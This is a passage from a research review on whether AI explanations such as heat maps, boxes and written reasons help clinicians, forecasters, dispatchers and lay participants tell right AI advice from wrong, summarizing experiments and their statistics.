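In *Effect of System Type and Information on Miners' Decisions and Trust*, Owusu-Tweneboah, Awuah-Offei and colleagues asked survey participants how they would react to a message about rising gas levels in an underground mine, a warning that might require immediate action. The researchers varied whether the warning came from a person or an AI and how much they told participants about the monitoring system. The amount of information significantly influenced both trust and decisions.

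Information about a system is different from an explanation of a particular alert. Each participant also responded to only one scenario, so a change in their decisions can't show whether the information would help them tell a real gas leak from a faulty sensor.

Only four forecasters have given opinions on explanations. In *Explainable AI-Based Interface System for Weather Forecasting Model*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025) showed these forecasters, from the Korea Meteorological Administration, three versions of a screen for predicting rain up to six hours ahead. One gave only predictions. The other two added the model's past performance for the type of rain, a heat map of the radar data behind the prediction, and a confidence display. The forecasters trusted the predictions more with the explanations. But they found the heat maps hard to understand, and thought they were unlikely to use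 the heat maps or the confidence display in practice because they often have to decide quickly.

The heat maps were hard to read even though Kim and colleagues had chosen the most faithful of the methods they compared in a deletion test. The forecasters rated the screens but didn't have to decide whether to believe particular predictions, correct or incorrect.

In the same project, Kim and colleagues conclude that the model may be guessing when it predicts three or more hours ahead. This simpler finding could be more useful to forecasters, because they could learn it once and apply it to every prediction without reading a heat map. The model's prediction for a place depends mainly on radar data from within about 150 km, and weather can move 60 km in an hour. The model's F1 score for heavy rain, which accounts for both misses and false alarms and is 1 for perfect predictions, fell from 0.60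 at one hour ahead to 0.13 at six.

### Robots in burning buildings

In *When Robots Say No*, Webb, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested an explanation for a refusal rather than for an alert. Thirty-eight members of the public played a computer game in which they fought fires with a robot. Halfway through, the robot declined to help with a fire. Half of the players saw the message "I'm busy", and the other half read that the robot had to help someone evacuate first.

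Trust fell from about 8 to between 4 and 5 in both groups, on a scale from 1 to 10. By the end it had recovered to 7.9 among players who got the explanation and 6.2 among the others (p = .026). The robot was in fact helping someone, but the players couldn't see that. Their trust would presumably have recovered just as much if the explanation had been false, so the recovery doesn't show that they had learned when to trust the robot.

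Results from a longer questionnaire, given before and after the game, were less favorable to the explanation. Trust fell by 5.8 points among players who got the explanation and by 6.4 among those who didn't. The two falls are nearly the same size, although Webb and colleagues emphasize that only the second was statistically significant.

Other experiments with firefighting robots also provide only indirect evidence. For the bachelor's thesis *Influence of Global Explanations on Human Supervision and Trust in Agent*, Pandeva (2024) recruited 40 people, nearly all aged 19 to 24 and none described as emergency workers. A simulated robot made some decisions itself, such as whether to evacuate a victim before putting out a fire, and passed others to the human. Half of the participants saw how much each feature of the situation had contributed to the choice between deciding and handing over, and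 half saw a general rule. Neither trust nor satisfaction differed significantly between the groups. Both groups received explanations, so the result can't show whether explanations help.

One of the general rules gave a weak reason for handing over a decision. The robot could say that it judged the situation too morally sensitive and that this was true in 30.77% of similar cases, which implies that it would usually have made such a decision itself.

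*Agent Allocation of Moral Decisions in Human-Agent Teams* reports a similar simulation with 72 participants. Some saw contributing factors or possible consequences, and others got no extra information. People placed more moral trust in a robot that made fewer decisions on its own, and agreed with it more.

### Time pressure and workload

The drone project is the only one of these experiments that varied both workload and explanations. Participants answered in 3.2 seconds on average when they had 35 alerts and in 4.3 seconds when they had 15 (p = .002). They missed roughly 41% of the objects that deserved inspection under the heavier load and 25% under the lighter one, a difference that could be due to chance (p = .103). Explanations showed no sign of doing more good or harm when people were busier, but an experiment with eight participants could have detected only a very large difference.

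The explanations added work at the moment of decision. People who answer in three or four seconds have little time to read reasons, let alone check them, and the forecasters' comments suggest that a heat map would take longer than they have. In the policing experiment, some members of the public gave up on explanations they found hard to follow, even though they had three minutes.

Extra time can help people resist bad advice. *Human-AI Use Patterns for Decision-Making in Disaster Scenarios* (Domfeh and Dancy, 2025), a review of research on AI in disasters, describes an experiment by Rastogi and colleagues in which people disagreed with wrong AI predictions 48% of the time when they had 10 seconds and 67% when they had 25. People with more time might also have rejected more correct predictions, so these figures alone don't show that they were better at telling right predictions from wrong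 ones. Rastogi and colleagues then gave people more time when the AI's confidence was low. Combined with explanations, this made the human and AI more accurate together. Dispatchers can't spend an extra 15 seconds on every call, but software could prompt them to recheck its least certain alerts.

### How little has been tested

Domfeh and Dancy reviewed 51 studies of people working with AI in disasters. Most of the studies describe systems for tasks such as sorting social media posts, coordinating drones or planning deliveries. The review discusses only one study under the heading of explainable AI. That study found that explanations could build confidence but also mislead people. Domfeh and Dancy write that how well explanations work under mental load and stress "is not fully understood", and they call for tests in live use.

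Professionals are hard to recruit. An experiment with search robots, *Swift Trust in Mobile Ad Hoc Human-Robot Teams* (2024), had 20 members of the public and only two emergency workers. Those two, the retired officers, the Danish agency's staff and the Korean forecasters total 23 people, more than half of them retired. Trials with physicians have been much larger.

A fairly small test with responders could be useful. Suppose people accept 50% of wrong alerts that come without an explanation and 35% of those that come with one. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, researchers would need about 166 responses to wrong alerts in each group. If each person judged only four, as in the policing experiment, comparing one explanation with none would take 84 officers. Twelve officers could supply the same number of responses if each judged 28 wrong alerts, mixed in with correct ones.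 One person's answers tend to resemble each other, so the numbers needed would be somewhat higher, and a result from 12 officers might not hold for the rest of the force.

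## Experiments with clinicians shown right and wrong AI advice

Clinicians are the best available substitute for emergency workers because they also make serious decisions from incomplete information, often quickly, and are held accountable for their mistakes. They are also easier to recruit, and one trial had 457 participants. The researchers knew which AI advice was right, and several experiments compared advice with and without an explanation.

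These experiments resemble emergency work only in part. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies of clinicians using AI, each with at least 30 participants. In 29 of them the clinicians judged images or videos, only two took place in real clinical settings, and one recruited ambulance staff. A physician can look at an X-ray again, but a dispatcher has to question the caller to get more evidence. The advice in the experiments was also right much more often than emergency alerts usually are, about three times in four in two of the main experiments.

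### Biased models and heat maps of the wrong tissue

Sarah Jabbour, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, led the largest of the trials. Her team recruited hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states and showed them nine short case histories online. Every patient had acute respiratory failure, in which the lungs suddenly can't exchange enough oxygen and carbon dioxide. The clinicians saw each patient's symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and chest X-ray. They then judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease each were to have caused the respiratory failure. Accuracy was the share of these separate judgments that were correct.

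The first two cases had no AI advice and served as a baseline. The next six came with an AI's ratings of the three conditions. The ratings came from a standard model in three of these cases and from models that the team had deliberately biased in the other three. For 226 of the clinicians, a heat map on the X-ray showed which areas had most influenced the model. The other 231 saw only the ratings. The last case came with advice from an imaginary colleague.

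One biased model gave any patient aged 80 or over a high likelihood of pneumonia, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. The team had trained it to predict age and then presented it as a pneumonia detector. Its heat map for one patient highlighted the collarbones, chest bones and spine instead of the lungs. Low density in those bones is a sign of age. Another model was biased to diagnose heart failure in overweight people, and its map highlighted body fat, Jabbour's co-author Michael Sjoding told Axios in *AI guardrails can fall short in health care* (2023).

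Clinicians judged 73.0% of the conditions correctly without AI. Their accuracy with it was:

| | Ratings only | Ratings and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 75.9% (+2.9 points) | 77.4% (+4.4 points) |
| Biased models | 61.7% (−11.3 points) | 63.9% (−9.1 points) |

With heat maps, clinicians regained about 2.3 of the 11.3 points they lost to the biased models, but this gain could be due to chance. The 95% range runs from 2.7 points worse with the maps to 7.2 points better, so at best the maps made up less than two-thirds of the loss.

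The trial shows that heat maps were a poor safeguard. It doesn't suggest that they increased clinicians' reliance on the models, because accuracy was slightly higher with them for both kinds of model. The finding matters because the US Food and Drug Administration had asked developers to make their models' logic as transparent as possible so that clinicians could review it.

By a rough estimate from these figures, the AI without heat maps would do more harm than good if more than one in five cases resembled the biased ones. With heat maps, the limit would be about one in three, but the difference between the two limits is as uncertain as the 2.3 points.

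The failure surprised the researchers. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that they had thought the explanations were obvious because the model was "completely focused" on areas unrelated to the illness. They had expected clinicians to notice this and stop relying on the model.

To see from the highlighted areas that the model's rating deserved no weight, a clinician would have to know that the model had used those areas and that bones are the wrong place to look for pneumonia. AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that 66.7% of the participants did not know that AI could be systematically biased by patients' demographics. A clinician who has never heard of such a bias might easily mistake a highlighted spine for a flaw in the highlighting rather than a sign of a biased model.

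The map also gave clinicians little help with the diagnosis itself. It could give them a reason to ignore the AI, but it didn't show them anything about the lungs. A clinician who used it perfectly would have returned to the baseline of 73%, and only if they could disregard a high pneumonia rating they had already seen.

Most of the lost accuracy was in specificity, meaning that clinicians diagnosed conditions the patients didn't have. The equivalent in a dispatch center would be acting on false alerts. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024) reviewed 68 experiments with saliency maps and found the same weakness. The maps did not always enable people to recognize whether an AI had relied on the right features, and they led people to agree with predictions that were wrong or uncertain.

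Jabbour's participants were fairly young (median age 34) and were answering a web survey rather than treating patients. Radiologists might have understood the maps better. But an editorial published with the trial warned that the usual time pressures on clinicians were likely to make such errors worse.

Software could try to withhold wrong predictions instead of explaining them. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested this with clinicians deciding how to treat acute respiratory failure. The software showed inaccurate AI predictions to 125 clinicians and withheld them from another 134. Treatment accuracy was higher when the predictions were withheld, at 55%, and the false positive rate returned to its level without AI. But clinicians, at least those new to AI, also left more patients untreated who needed treatment. They may have taken the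 missing prediction as reassurance. Dispatchers could make the same mistake when their software misses a cardiac arrest. A system in real use would also have to estimate which of its predictions were wrong.

### Highlighted regions and similar X-rays

In a 2024 experiment by Drew Prinster and colleagues, three radiologists made the explanations by hand, whereas Jabbour's heat maps came from real models. Prinster's experiment therefore tested how physicians respond to a well-made display. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (Kraft, Theissler and colleagues, 2025) cites the experiment as evidence that the format of an explanation can change how much clinicians rely on AI, largely without their noticing.

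The participants were 220 US physicians: 132 radiologists and 88 who worked in internal or emergency medicine. Three-quarters were residents. Each physician read eight chest X-rays with advice from a supposed AI called ChestAId, which the researchers said was about as good as an expert. The advice was right for six X-rays and wrong for two, in a random arrangement. Physicians looked at each X-ray before they saw the advice, and could then accept, modify or reject it.

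Some physicians saw boxes around the regions of the X-ray that had supposedly informed the advice. The others saw the X-ray next to a typical example of the suggested diagnosis, with a note that the AI had found the two similar. Because every physician got one of these explanations, the experiment can't show whether either kind is better than advice with no explanation.

| Advice | Explanation | Correct diagnoses | Average time on the advice |
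|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Boxes | 541 of 583 (92.8%) | 19.0 s |
| Right | Similar X-ray | 617 of 723 (85.3%) | 22.7 s |
| Wrong | Boxes | 45 of 191 (23.6%) | 19.6 s |
| Wrong | Similar X-ray | 62 of 238 (26.1%) | 23.5 s |

The gain from boxes when the advice was right is well established (adjusted p < .001), but the small loss when the advice was wrong is not well established. Each physician saw only two pieces of wrong advice, and a simple calculation from the counts puts the effect of boxes in those cases between a loss of about 11 points and a gain of about 6.

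The researchers measured trust by behavior, as how far a physician's diagnosis moved toward the AI's advice per second spent considering it, which they call "reliance without verification". Boxes made physicians agree faster than similar X-rays did, and the difference was almost the same when the advice was right (1.37) as when it was wrong (1.32). But there was no detectable difference between the two kinds of explanation in physicians' confidence in their diagnoses or in how useful they rated the advice.

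The diagnoses suggest that inflated trust is only part of the explanation. If every correct diagnosis after right advice and every mistaken one after wrong advice counts as following the AI, sensitivity (d′) was about 0.74 with boxes and 0.41 with similar X-rays, and the criterion (c) was about −1.09 and −0.85 respectively. By this rough estimate, boxes made physicians more willing to agree with the AI than similar X-rays did, and somewhat better at telling right advice from wrong. The improvement in d′ is only just larger than chance would explain, even if every answer is treated as independent.

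Results for individual X-rays suggest how boxes could do both. When the advice was right, 64% of physicians with boxes diagnosed a broken rib, which is easy to overlook, compared with 46% of those without boxes. For a hiatus hernia, where part of the stomach pushes up into the chest, the figures were 97% and 80%. In both cases the box led physicians to something they could see for themselves. For pneumonia in the upper right lung, a more familiar problem, boxes made no real difference (94% and 96%).

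For one normal X-ray, the wrong advice was a diagnosis of pneumonia. Only 6 of the 28 physicians shown boxes correctly called the X-ray normal, compared with 11 of the 28 shown a similar X-ray. Those shown boxes spent an average of 16 seconds on the advice, and the others spent 30. These numbers are too small to prove much, but a box around healthy lung may have made physicians more likely to see pneumonia that wasn't there. The radiologists who found AI-highlighted spots suspicious on harmless lung scans seem to have had the same difficulty.

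Each piece of advice also carried a confidence level between 65% and 94%. The researchers had chosen these levels at random, so they did not indicate whether the advice was right, but they still influenced people. When the advice was right, internal and emergency physicians did better with boxes than with similar X-rays only if the stated confidence was high, while radiologists did so only if it was low. A confidence figure that nobody has checked against outcomes could influence dispatchers too.

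Whether boxes are the better choice depends on how often the AI is right. They did 7.5 points better than similar X-rays when it was right and 2.5 points worse when it was wrong. On these averages, boxes would do better overall only if more than a quarter of the advice was right. In the experiment, three-quarters of it was. At the Copenhagen alerts' rate of 18%, boxes would have done slightly worse. Staff who got that much wrong advice would presumably become warier of it, so the calculation shows only that the experiment's result may not carry over.

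### When all the advice is right

*Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2023) compared advice with and without an explanation. In the study, 223 physicians reviewed eight chest X-rays, each with a suggested diagnosis. Half of each physician's cases also had arrows pointing to the area the diagnosis was based on. The arrows improved the accuracy of internal and emergency medicine physicians by 5.66 percentage points (p = .042). Radiologists improved by 3.41 points, which could be chance (p = .120).

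All of the advice was correct, and the researchers counted a diagnosis as accurate if the physician agreed with the advice. A physician who accepted all of it without looking at the X-rays would have scored 100%. The gain in accuracy therefore shows that arrows made non-specialists more willing to accept correct advice, but not whether they would also have accepted more wrong advice.

Gaube and colleagues chose this design to test an ideal case in which the advice is almost never wrong. They also worried that, with only eight cases, a few errors would make physicians dismiss the advisor. They doubt that their participants would have caught wrong advice, because physicians in an earlier experiment with the same X-rays often failed to catch it.

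The arrows' effect may also have had little to do with AI. Half of the physicians were told that the advice came from an AI, and the other half that it came from an experienced radiologist. The researchers' estimates imply that arrows multiplied the odds of agreement by about 2.3 when the advice supposedly came from the radiologist, but by only about 1.3 when it supposedly came from the AI. The difference could be due to chance, but most of the evidence for a benefit comes from physicians who were told the advice was a radiologist's.

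An emergency physician on a night shift may have to read an X-ray without a radiologist, so a gain of over five points would be valuable if the software were nearly always right. The same gain would be concerning for a typical emergency alert.

### Mammograms with wrong suggestions

In *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists’ decisions*, a pilot study by Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues (2023), 92 radiologists scored 15 mammograms on a standard five-point scale, giving each breast a separate score. They received suggested scores that were presented as coming from an AI, and 8 of the 30 suggestions were wrong. Some radiologists got only the suggestions. Others could also open a heat map, and a third group could open the heat map and a bar chart showing how much features such as shape, density and the patient's age had contributed to the suggested score.

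After a correct AI suggestion, 78% of the radiologists' scores were correct, and after an incorrect one, 72% were incorrect. Errors did not differ significantly among radiologists given no explanation, a heat map, or both a heat map and a chart.

The 72% somewhat overstates the AI's influence. Six of the eight wrong suggestions were off by only one point, and radiologists often disagree by that much. Nobody scored the mammograms without AI, so it is unclear how many of the mistakes radiologists would have made on their own. But their errors mostly went in the same direction as the AI's, and the largest occurred where the AI was furthest off, which is strong evidence that the suggestions misled them.

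The radiologists opened the heat maps in 83% of the cases where they could, usually before looking at the AI's suggestion. They looked at the bar chart for more than two seconds in only 9% of cases, so its failure shows mainly that busy experts don't open bar charts. The heat maps failed even though the radiologists used them. An unfaithful explanation method can't be the reason, because a senior radiologist had drawn the maps by hand.

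The same study tested whether warnings reduce errors. In a second part, all the radiologists had both explanations, but they first watched a video about the pitfalls of medical AI, a video about its strengths, a mixture of the two, or no video. The groups' errors did not differ significantly. This small but direct test is discouraging for the EU AI Act's idea that people should "remain aware" of automation bias. With 92 radiologists spread over seven groups, the study could have missed a modest benefit from either the videos or the explanations.

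Time seems to have mattered more. Radiologists were more accurate when they spent longer than average on a case. When they saw a wrong suggestion and still scored the case correctly, they took 89 seconds on average, compared with 79 seconds over all cases. The comparison is imperfect because harder cases also take longer. Dispatchers, however, rarely have 89 seconds to question an alert.

### What the explanation adds to the answer

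An AI's explanations can look useful when its predictions are what improved people's decisions, because people usually see the two together. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reports a study that measured their effects separately. Thirty-five neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans first without AI, then with an AI's prediction, and then with a saliency map as well. Their accuracy was 82.5% without AI, 87.7% with the prediction and 88.5% with the map added.

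The gain from the last step, adding the map, was not statistically significant. It amounts to about seven more correct readings out of 875, if every surgeon read every scan. The order of the steps should have favored the map, because the surgeons had already seen each scan twice by then. They had also seen each scan once before getting the prediction, so some of the prediction's 5.2-point gain over reading alone may have come from a second look.

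Ud Din and colleagues also describe a test in a working emergency department, the only real-time clinical deployment among the eight most rigorous studies in their review. Forty-five physicians received AI predictions with Grad-CAM heat maps while treating patients. The model was highly accurate, but the physicians didn't change their diagnoses.

Some ethicists think dispatchers in Copenhagen ignored correct alerts partly because they couldn't see the reasons for them. The emergency physicians in this study could see heat maps and still didn't act on the advice. They may have been right to rely on their own examination of the patient, and a list of words might work better than a heat map. But the study weakens the idea that showing reasons is enough to make professionals use a good system.

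Explanations can also raise confidence without improving decisions. He, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, built a system that recommends insulin doses and lists the factors behind each one. Junior clinicians chose doses more accurately with its help, which gave them some reason for the greater confidence they reported. Senior clinicians also reported more confidence, but their accuracy hardly changed, so the increase was close to inflated trust.

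The way He and colleagues made their explanations could add to this problem. They used a method related to SHAP, then added constraints over several rounds of review by three specialists until the explanations agreed with medical common sense. The constraints changed the explanations but not the model that recommended the doses. This makes the explanations easier to follow and may remove errors introduced by the explanation method, but it could also hide a real fault in the model. If Jabbour's team had corrected its heat maps in this way, the maps might have highlighted the lungs while the pneumonia model still used age.

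Kraft and colleagues found a more favorable result in sleep medicine. They had eight professional scorers mark brief disruptions of sleep in overnight recordings of brain activity and other signals. The scorers worked alone, with an AI that only marked the events, or with an AI that also explained its marks. The explanations showed the AI's confidence, its threshold for marking an event, and the parts of the signals that had influenced it most. Scorers used the AI either from the start or as a check after they had finished.

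Explanations helped most in that final check, when the scorers' performance at identifying individual events was about 30% better, at the median, than with the unexplained AI. This effect was much larger than in any of the X-ray experiments, plausibly because the explanations helped scorers reject false alarms. The team had set the AI's threshold to avoid missing events, which meant more false alarms for the scorers to remove. A scorer who had already been through the recording could look at the signals that the explanation pointed to and judge whether the sleeper had really been disturbed.

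The comparison has weaknesses besides its eight participants. The explained version included confidence levels, so the signal highlights may not account for all of the benefit. Kraft and colleagues also scored participants against two standards, one of which was the clinical standard they had used to train the AI. Agreeing with the AI would tend to raise a participant's score on that standard, even if the AI had reproduced errors in it. The explained version also took longer to use, which a service could accept when reviewing calls the next morning, but probably not during the call.

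### When explanations helped

Thirteen of the studies that Jackson and colleagues reviewed measured whether explanations changed clinicians' performance. Explanations improved it in five, made no difference in six and worsened it in two. Clinicians' trust and similar attitudes rose in four studies, fell in three and stayed the same in three. In two of the three studies where trust fell, it fell because the explanation accompanied wrong advice, and a useful explanation should lower trust in such advice.

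The five successes look weaker because two of them are also among three studies in which, according to the review, explanations made clinicians more likely to accept wrong advice. Performance could still improve overall, because the AI was usually right. One of the two appears to be Prinster's experiment, which only compared one kind of explanation with another.

Ud Din and colleagues reviewed 51 studies of medical imaging and reported much more positive results. Explanations improved trust in 24 of the 33 studies that measured it explicitly, and decisions in 23 of 34. But the review includes comparisons with no AI as well as with unexplained AI. For example, the reviewers counted the neurosurgeons' rise from 82.5% to 88.5% as a positive effect on decisions, although the saliency map accounted for only 0.8 of those six percentage points. Most of the studies were also small, with a median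 of 10 clinicians, and the reviewers rated about 60% of the studies as having a high risk of bias.

Only six of the 51 studies explicitly tested whether explanations protect clinicians from wrong predictions. Two found that explanations helped, two found that they made things worse, one found no effect and one had mixed results. In one of the two studies where explanations made things worse, the researchers chose cases in which the AI was wrong, and clinicians followed its advice in 86% of them. In the other, 28 clinicians diagnosed breast cancer, and more detailed explanations lowered their accuracy but had no effect on their trust.

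Studies disagree partly because their AIs differ in how often they are right, and an accurate AI can make even an uninformative display look helpful. This was most likely with Gaube's arrows, since the AI advice in that study was always correct. It is much less likely with emergency alerts for rare events, many of which are false alarms.

The benefits were clearest for less experienced clinicians, such as Gaube's non-specialists and He's junior doctors, because they had more to learn from the display. But two of the studies in Jackson and colleagues' review found that experts were less likely than others to follow incorrect AI advice. A new dispatcher might therefore gain the most from an explained alert when it is right and lose the most when it is wrong, so a service should measure the two effects separately for new and experienced staff.

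The most promising results came when an explanation led people to evidence they knew how to judge. A radiologist can look inside a box and see a broken rib, and a sleep scorer can inspect the highlighted signal. Jabbour's maps of bone gave clinicians a reason to doubt the AI but no better evidence about the lungs. Showing people where to look isn't always enough, because the AI's diagnosis can influence what they think they see there, as the box around healthy lung suggests.

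In both imaging studies where explanations protected clinicians from wrong predictions, the explanations were designed to do so. One study made it harder to accept the AI's answer, and the other showed contrasting explanations instead of a single argument for that answer.

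## Experiments with the general public and pooled results

Clinicians' time is expensive, so researchers have usually shown each of them only a few wrong predictions. Members of the public are easier to recruit. Seven experiments from 2024 to 2026 had 1,122 participants in total. In most of these experiments, the researchers set how often the AI was wrong.

The participants had no special expertise, though, and little to lose. They named birds, priced cars and houses, or solved puzzles, and some of those naming birds earned five US cents per correct answer. They also had plenty of time. People judging whether twelve used cars were worth more than a set price took nearly 14 minutes on average. These experiments are therefore better evidence of how explanations affect judgment in general than of how a dispatcher would treat an alert.

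### Reasons with nothing in them

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, a 2021 paper by Gagan Bansal and colleagues, shaped much of this research. It found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's advice, whether or not the advice was correct.

Psychologists knew of one possible cause long before AI. In a 1978 experiment by Ellen Langer and colleagues, someone asked people at a photocopier to let them go first with five pages. 60% agreed when the person gave no reason, 94% when the person claimed to be in a rush, and 93% when the person gave the empty reason that they had to make copies. When the request was for twenty pages, 24% agreed with either no reason or the empty one, and 42% agreed when the person claimed to be in a rush. People trust AI advice about as much with placebo explanations as with real ones, which fits the idea that explanations work partly by making a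 system look competent.

Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024), in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, object that the mere presence of an explanation can't be the whole answer, because explanations sometimes help. They describe a rival theory by Vasconcelos and colleagues that people weigh the effort of checking an explanation against the consequences of being wrong. In five studies, Vasconcelos and colleagues found that explanations reduced over-reliance when they were easier to understand, and that people used them more when they stood to gain more from a right answer. The photocopier results also fit this theory, since people seem to have paid attention to the reason once the favor was large. It's hard to say what the theory predicts for a dispatcher, because a mistake on an emergency call can do great harm, but so can the time spent checking.

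### Confidence without accuracy

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 27 master's students had to find the missing panel in grids of shapes. As in the experiment with neurosurgeons, they saw the AI's answer and its explanation one at a time. The students first chose an answer and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. They could revise both after seeing the AI's answer, and again after seeing the explanation, which was either a heat map or a few sentences by a language model.

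| | Before the AI | After its answer | After its explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 37.0% | 49.8% | 48.8% |
| Average confidence, 1 to 5 | 3.66 | 3.61 | 3.81 |

The AI's answer raised accuracy by almost 13 points but did not raise confidence. Adding the explanation raised confidence (p = .010) but did not significantly change accuracy (p = .960).

This experiment shows miscalibrated confidence more clearly than any other. The students became more confident in their answers without being right more often. The experiment compared the same students on the same puzzles, with the AI's answer already in front of them, so neither a better AI nor a more trusting group of people can explain the rise in confidence. The students may not have ended up overconfident, though, because a 4 on a five-point scale doesn't correspond to any particular percentage.

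The explanation didn't help students spot the AI's mistakes either. Cohen and colleagues analyzed 206 cases in which a student's first answer differed from the AI's. When the AI was right, students had adopted its answer in 64.8% of cases before the explanation and 62.0% after it. When the AI was wrong, they had the correct answer in 33.7% of cases both before and after the explanation.

A third look at the puzzle might have made students surer even without an explanation, and no group was included to test this. With only 27 students, the experiment could also have missed a modest gain in accuracy.

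Students were also less likely to switch to the AI's answer when they were more confident in their first answer. Those who rated their confidence at 1 switched 81.8% of the time, compared with 35.9% of the time for those who rated it at 5. A dispatcher who is sure that the caller's father has only fainted may be just as hard to persuade, and the alert matters most if that dispatcher is wrong.

In a second experiment with the same kind of puzzle, Cohen and colleagues divided 100 students into five groups. Accuracy was 24.6% without AI and between 53.5% and 60.5% with it. Adding explanations or heat maps to the AI's answer did not detectably improve accuracy. Students with written explanations corrected 16.2% of the AI's mistakes, compared with 37.5% for those who saw the probability the AI gave each option, though the differences between groups could be due to chance (p = .055).

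### Written arguments that did help

The team's third experiment had a very different result. Eighty students answered ten questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, which asks people to analyze short written arguments. The AI answered six of the ten correctly.

| | Followed right advice | Corrected wrong advice | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
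| With probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| With an expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| With an AI-written explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

AI-written explanations made students more likely to follow right advice and to correct wrong advice, much like explanation B in the example of 100 alerts. Only students given these explanations did better than the AI alone, which scored 60%. The expert explanations from Bansal's study helped much less.

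Cohen and colleagues suggest that written explanations suit a written task, whereas a student solving a visual puzzle has to translate the words back into shapes. An LSAT question also contains everything needed to answer it, so a reader can test each step of the argument against the passage. The transcript of an emergency call doesn't contain everything needed to reach the answer, and highlighting a word such as "snoring" gives the reader no argument to test.

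The gain in corrected mistakes is probably real. The percentages imply 38 corrections out of 80 with AI-written explanations and 22 out of 80 without, and a simple calculation puts the gain between about 5 and 35 percentage points. But all the students saw the same four wrong answers, and the explanations for those four may have been unusually easy to recognize as wrong. Even in the best group, students left more than half of the AI's mistakes uncorrected.

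Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) found in *When AI Persuades* that people can have great difficulty telling sound written explanations from misleading ones. They showed each of 205 people 40 exam-style questions, along with an AI's answer and explanation for each question. Ten of the answers were right and had sound explanations, and 30 were wrong and had misleading ones. Participants rated their trust from 1 to 7 and said what it was based on.

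In about 65% of cases, people said they had relied mainly on the explanation. Their trust in these cases averaged 4.59 for right answers and 4.53 for wrong ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = .253). When they relied on their own knowledge, their trust averaged 5.76 for right answers and 4.47 for wrong ones. People's own knowledge was therefore much better evidence of whether an answer was right than a convincing explanation, which was almost no evidence at all.

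This comparison probably makes people's own knowledge look more useful than it is, since they would have relied on it mostly when they knew the answer. Fan and colleagues also had no group without explanations, so they can't show that the misleading ones raised trust, only that people trusted them about as much as the sound ones. They measured trust by ratings, not by what people did. The result is somewhat encouraging for experienced responders, who know more about their work than the public does about exam questions, but people need explanations most when they don't know enough themselves.

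### How an explanation might lead to a mistake

In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues tried to trace the steps between seeing an explanation and accepting wrong advice from an AI. In their online experiment, 200 people judged whether each of twelve used cars was worth more than $15,000, first alone and then with an AI's advice. About half of the participants also saw SHAP scores for the car's features. The researchers set the AI to give wrong advice half the time.

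On average, each person switched from a right answer to a wrong one 1.0 times and from wrong to right 0.6 times, so the advice did slightly more harm than good. The reported correlations imply that people given explanations each made about 0.3 more switches to a wrong answer and 0.1 more to a right one, but either difference could be due to chance.

After the twelve cars, participants rated how clear the AI's reasoning was, how competent they thought it was, and how far it was responsible for the outcome. Matschak and colleagues then used mediation analysis, which estimates how strongly each step in a supposed chain of causes is linked to the next and multiplies the links together. For perceived clarity and bad switches, their figures are

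$$\underbrace{-0.255}_{\text{direct}} \;+\; \underbrace{0.796 \times 0.265}_{\text{through trust}} \;+\; \underbrace{0.664 \times 0.327}_{\text{through responsibility}} \;=\; +0.173.$$

Among people with equal trust in the AI and an equal sense of its responsibility, those who found it one standard deviation clearer made 0.255 standard deviations fewer bad switches. But people who found the AI clearer also trusted it more and held it more responsible, and both were associated with more bad switches. These indirect effects add up to an increase of 0.428 standard deviations, which is larger than the direct reduction.

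An explanation could plausibly help someone notice a mistake and also make them feel that the AI is competent and partly responsible for the outcome. But the evidence that this happened is weak, because the researchers randomized only the explanations and measured clarity, trust and responsibility after the decisions. People who had already followed the AI many times may have rated it highly to be consistent with their own choices.

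The direct benefit is especially doubtful. It appears only after the analysis adjusts for trust and responsibility, and it is barely significant (p = .045). Clarity and trust were closely correlated (0.77), and before any adjustment, people who found the AI clearer made slightly more bad switches. The explanations also raised perceived clarity by only 0.192, so the model implies that they had a negligible effect on bad switches, about 0.03 standard deviations (0.192 × 0.173).

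Clarity had nearly the same total effect on good switches (0.174) as on bad ones (0.173). This looks more like a general readiness to follow the AI than an ability to tell when it was right. A stronger test of the responsibility step would change responsibility directly, for example by telling half the participants that they would have to justify their decisions. Dispatchers already know that they may have to justify theirs, so the responsibility effect could be smaller for them.

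### Feature scores, examples and intervals

The type of explanation could also matter. Casolin and colleagues asked 274 people to identify birds in twelve photographs, first alone and then with advice from an AI that was right on seven of them. One group saw only the advice. The others also saw SHAP highlights on the photograph, two similar photographs from the AI's training data, or both. The table includes RAIR (mistakes corrected when the AI was right) and RSR (correct answers kept when the AI was wrong).

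| | Accuracy before advice | Accuracy after advice | RAIR | RSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 59.7% | 66.9% | 0.41 | 0.89 |
| With highlights | 61.4% | 65.5% | 0.33 | 0.84 |
| With similar photographs | 58.1% | 65.4% | 0.49 | 0.79 |
| With both | 57.8% | 63.4% | 0.50 | 0.73 |

No type of explanation improved on the advice alone. People who saw similar photographs, with or without highlights, followed correct advice more often than those who saw only highlights. But they also abandoned correct answers more often than people who were given no explanation.

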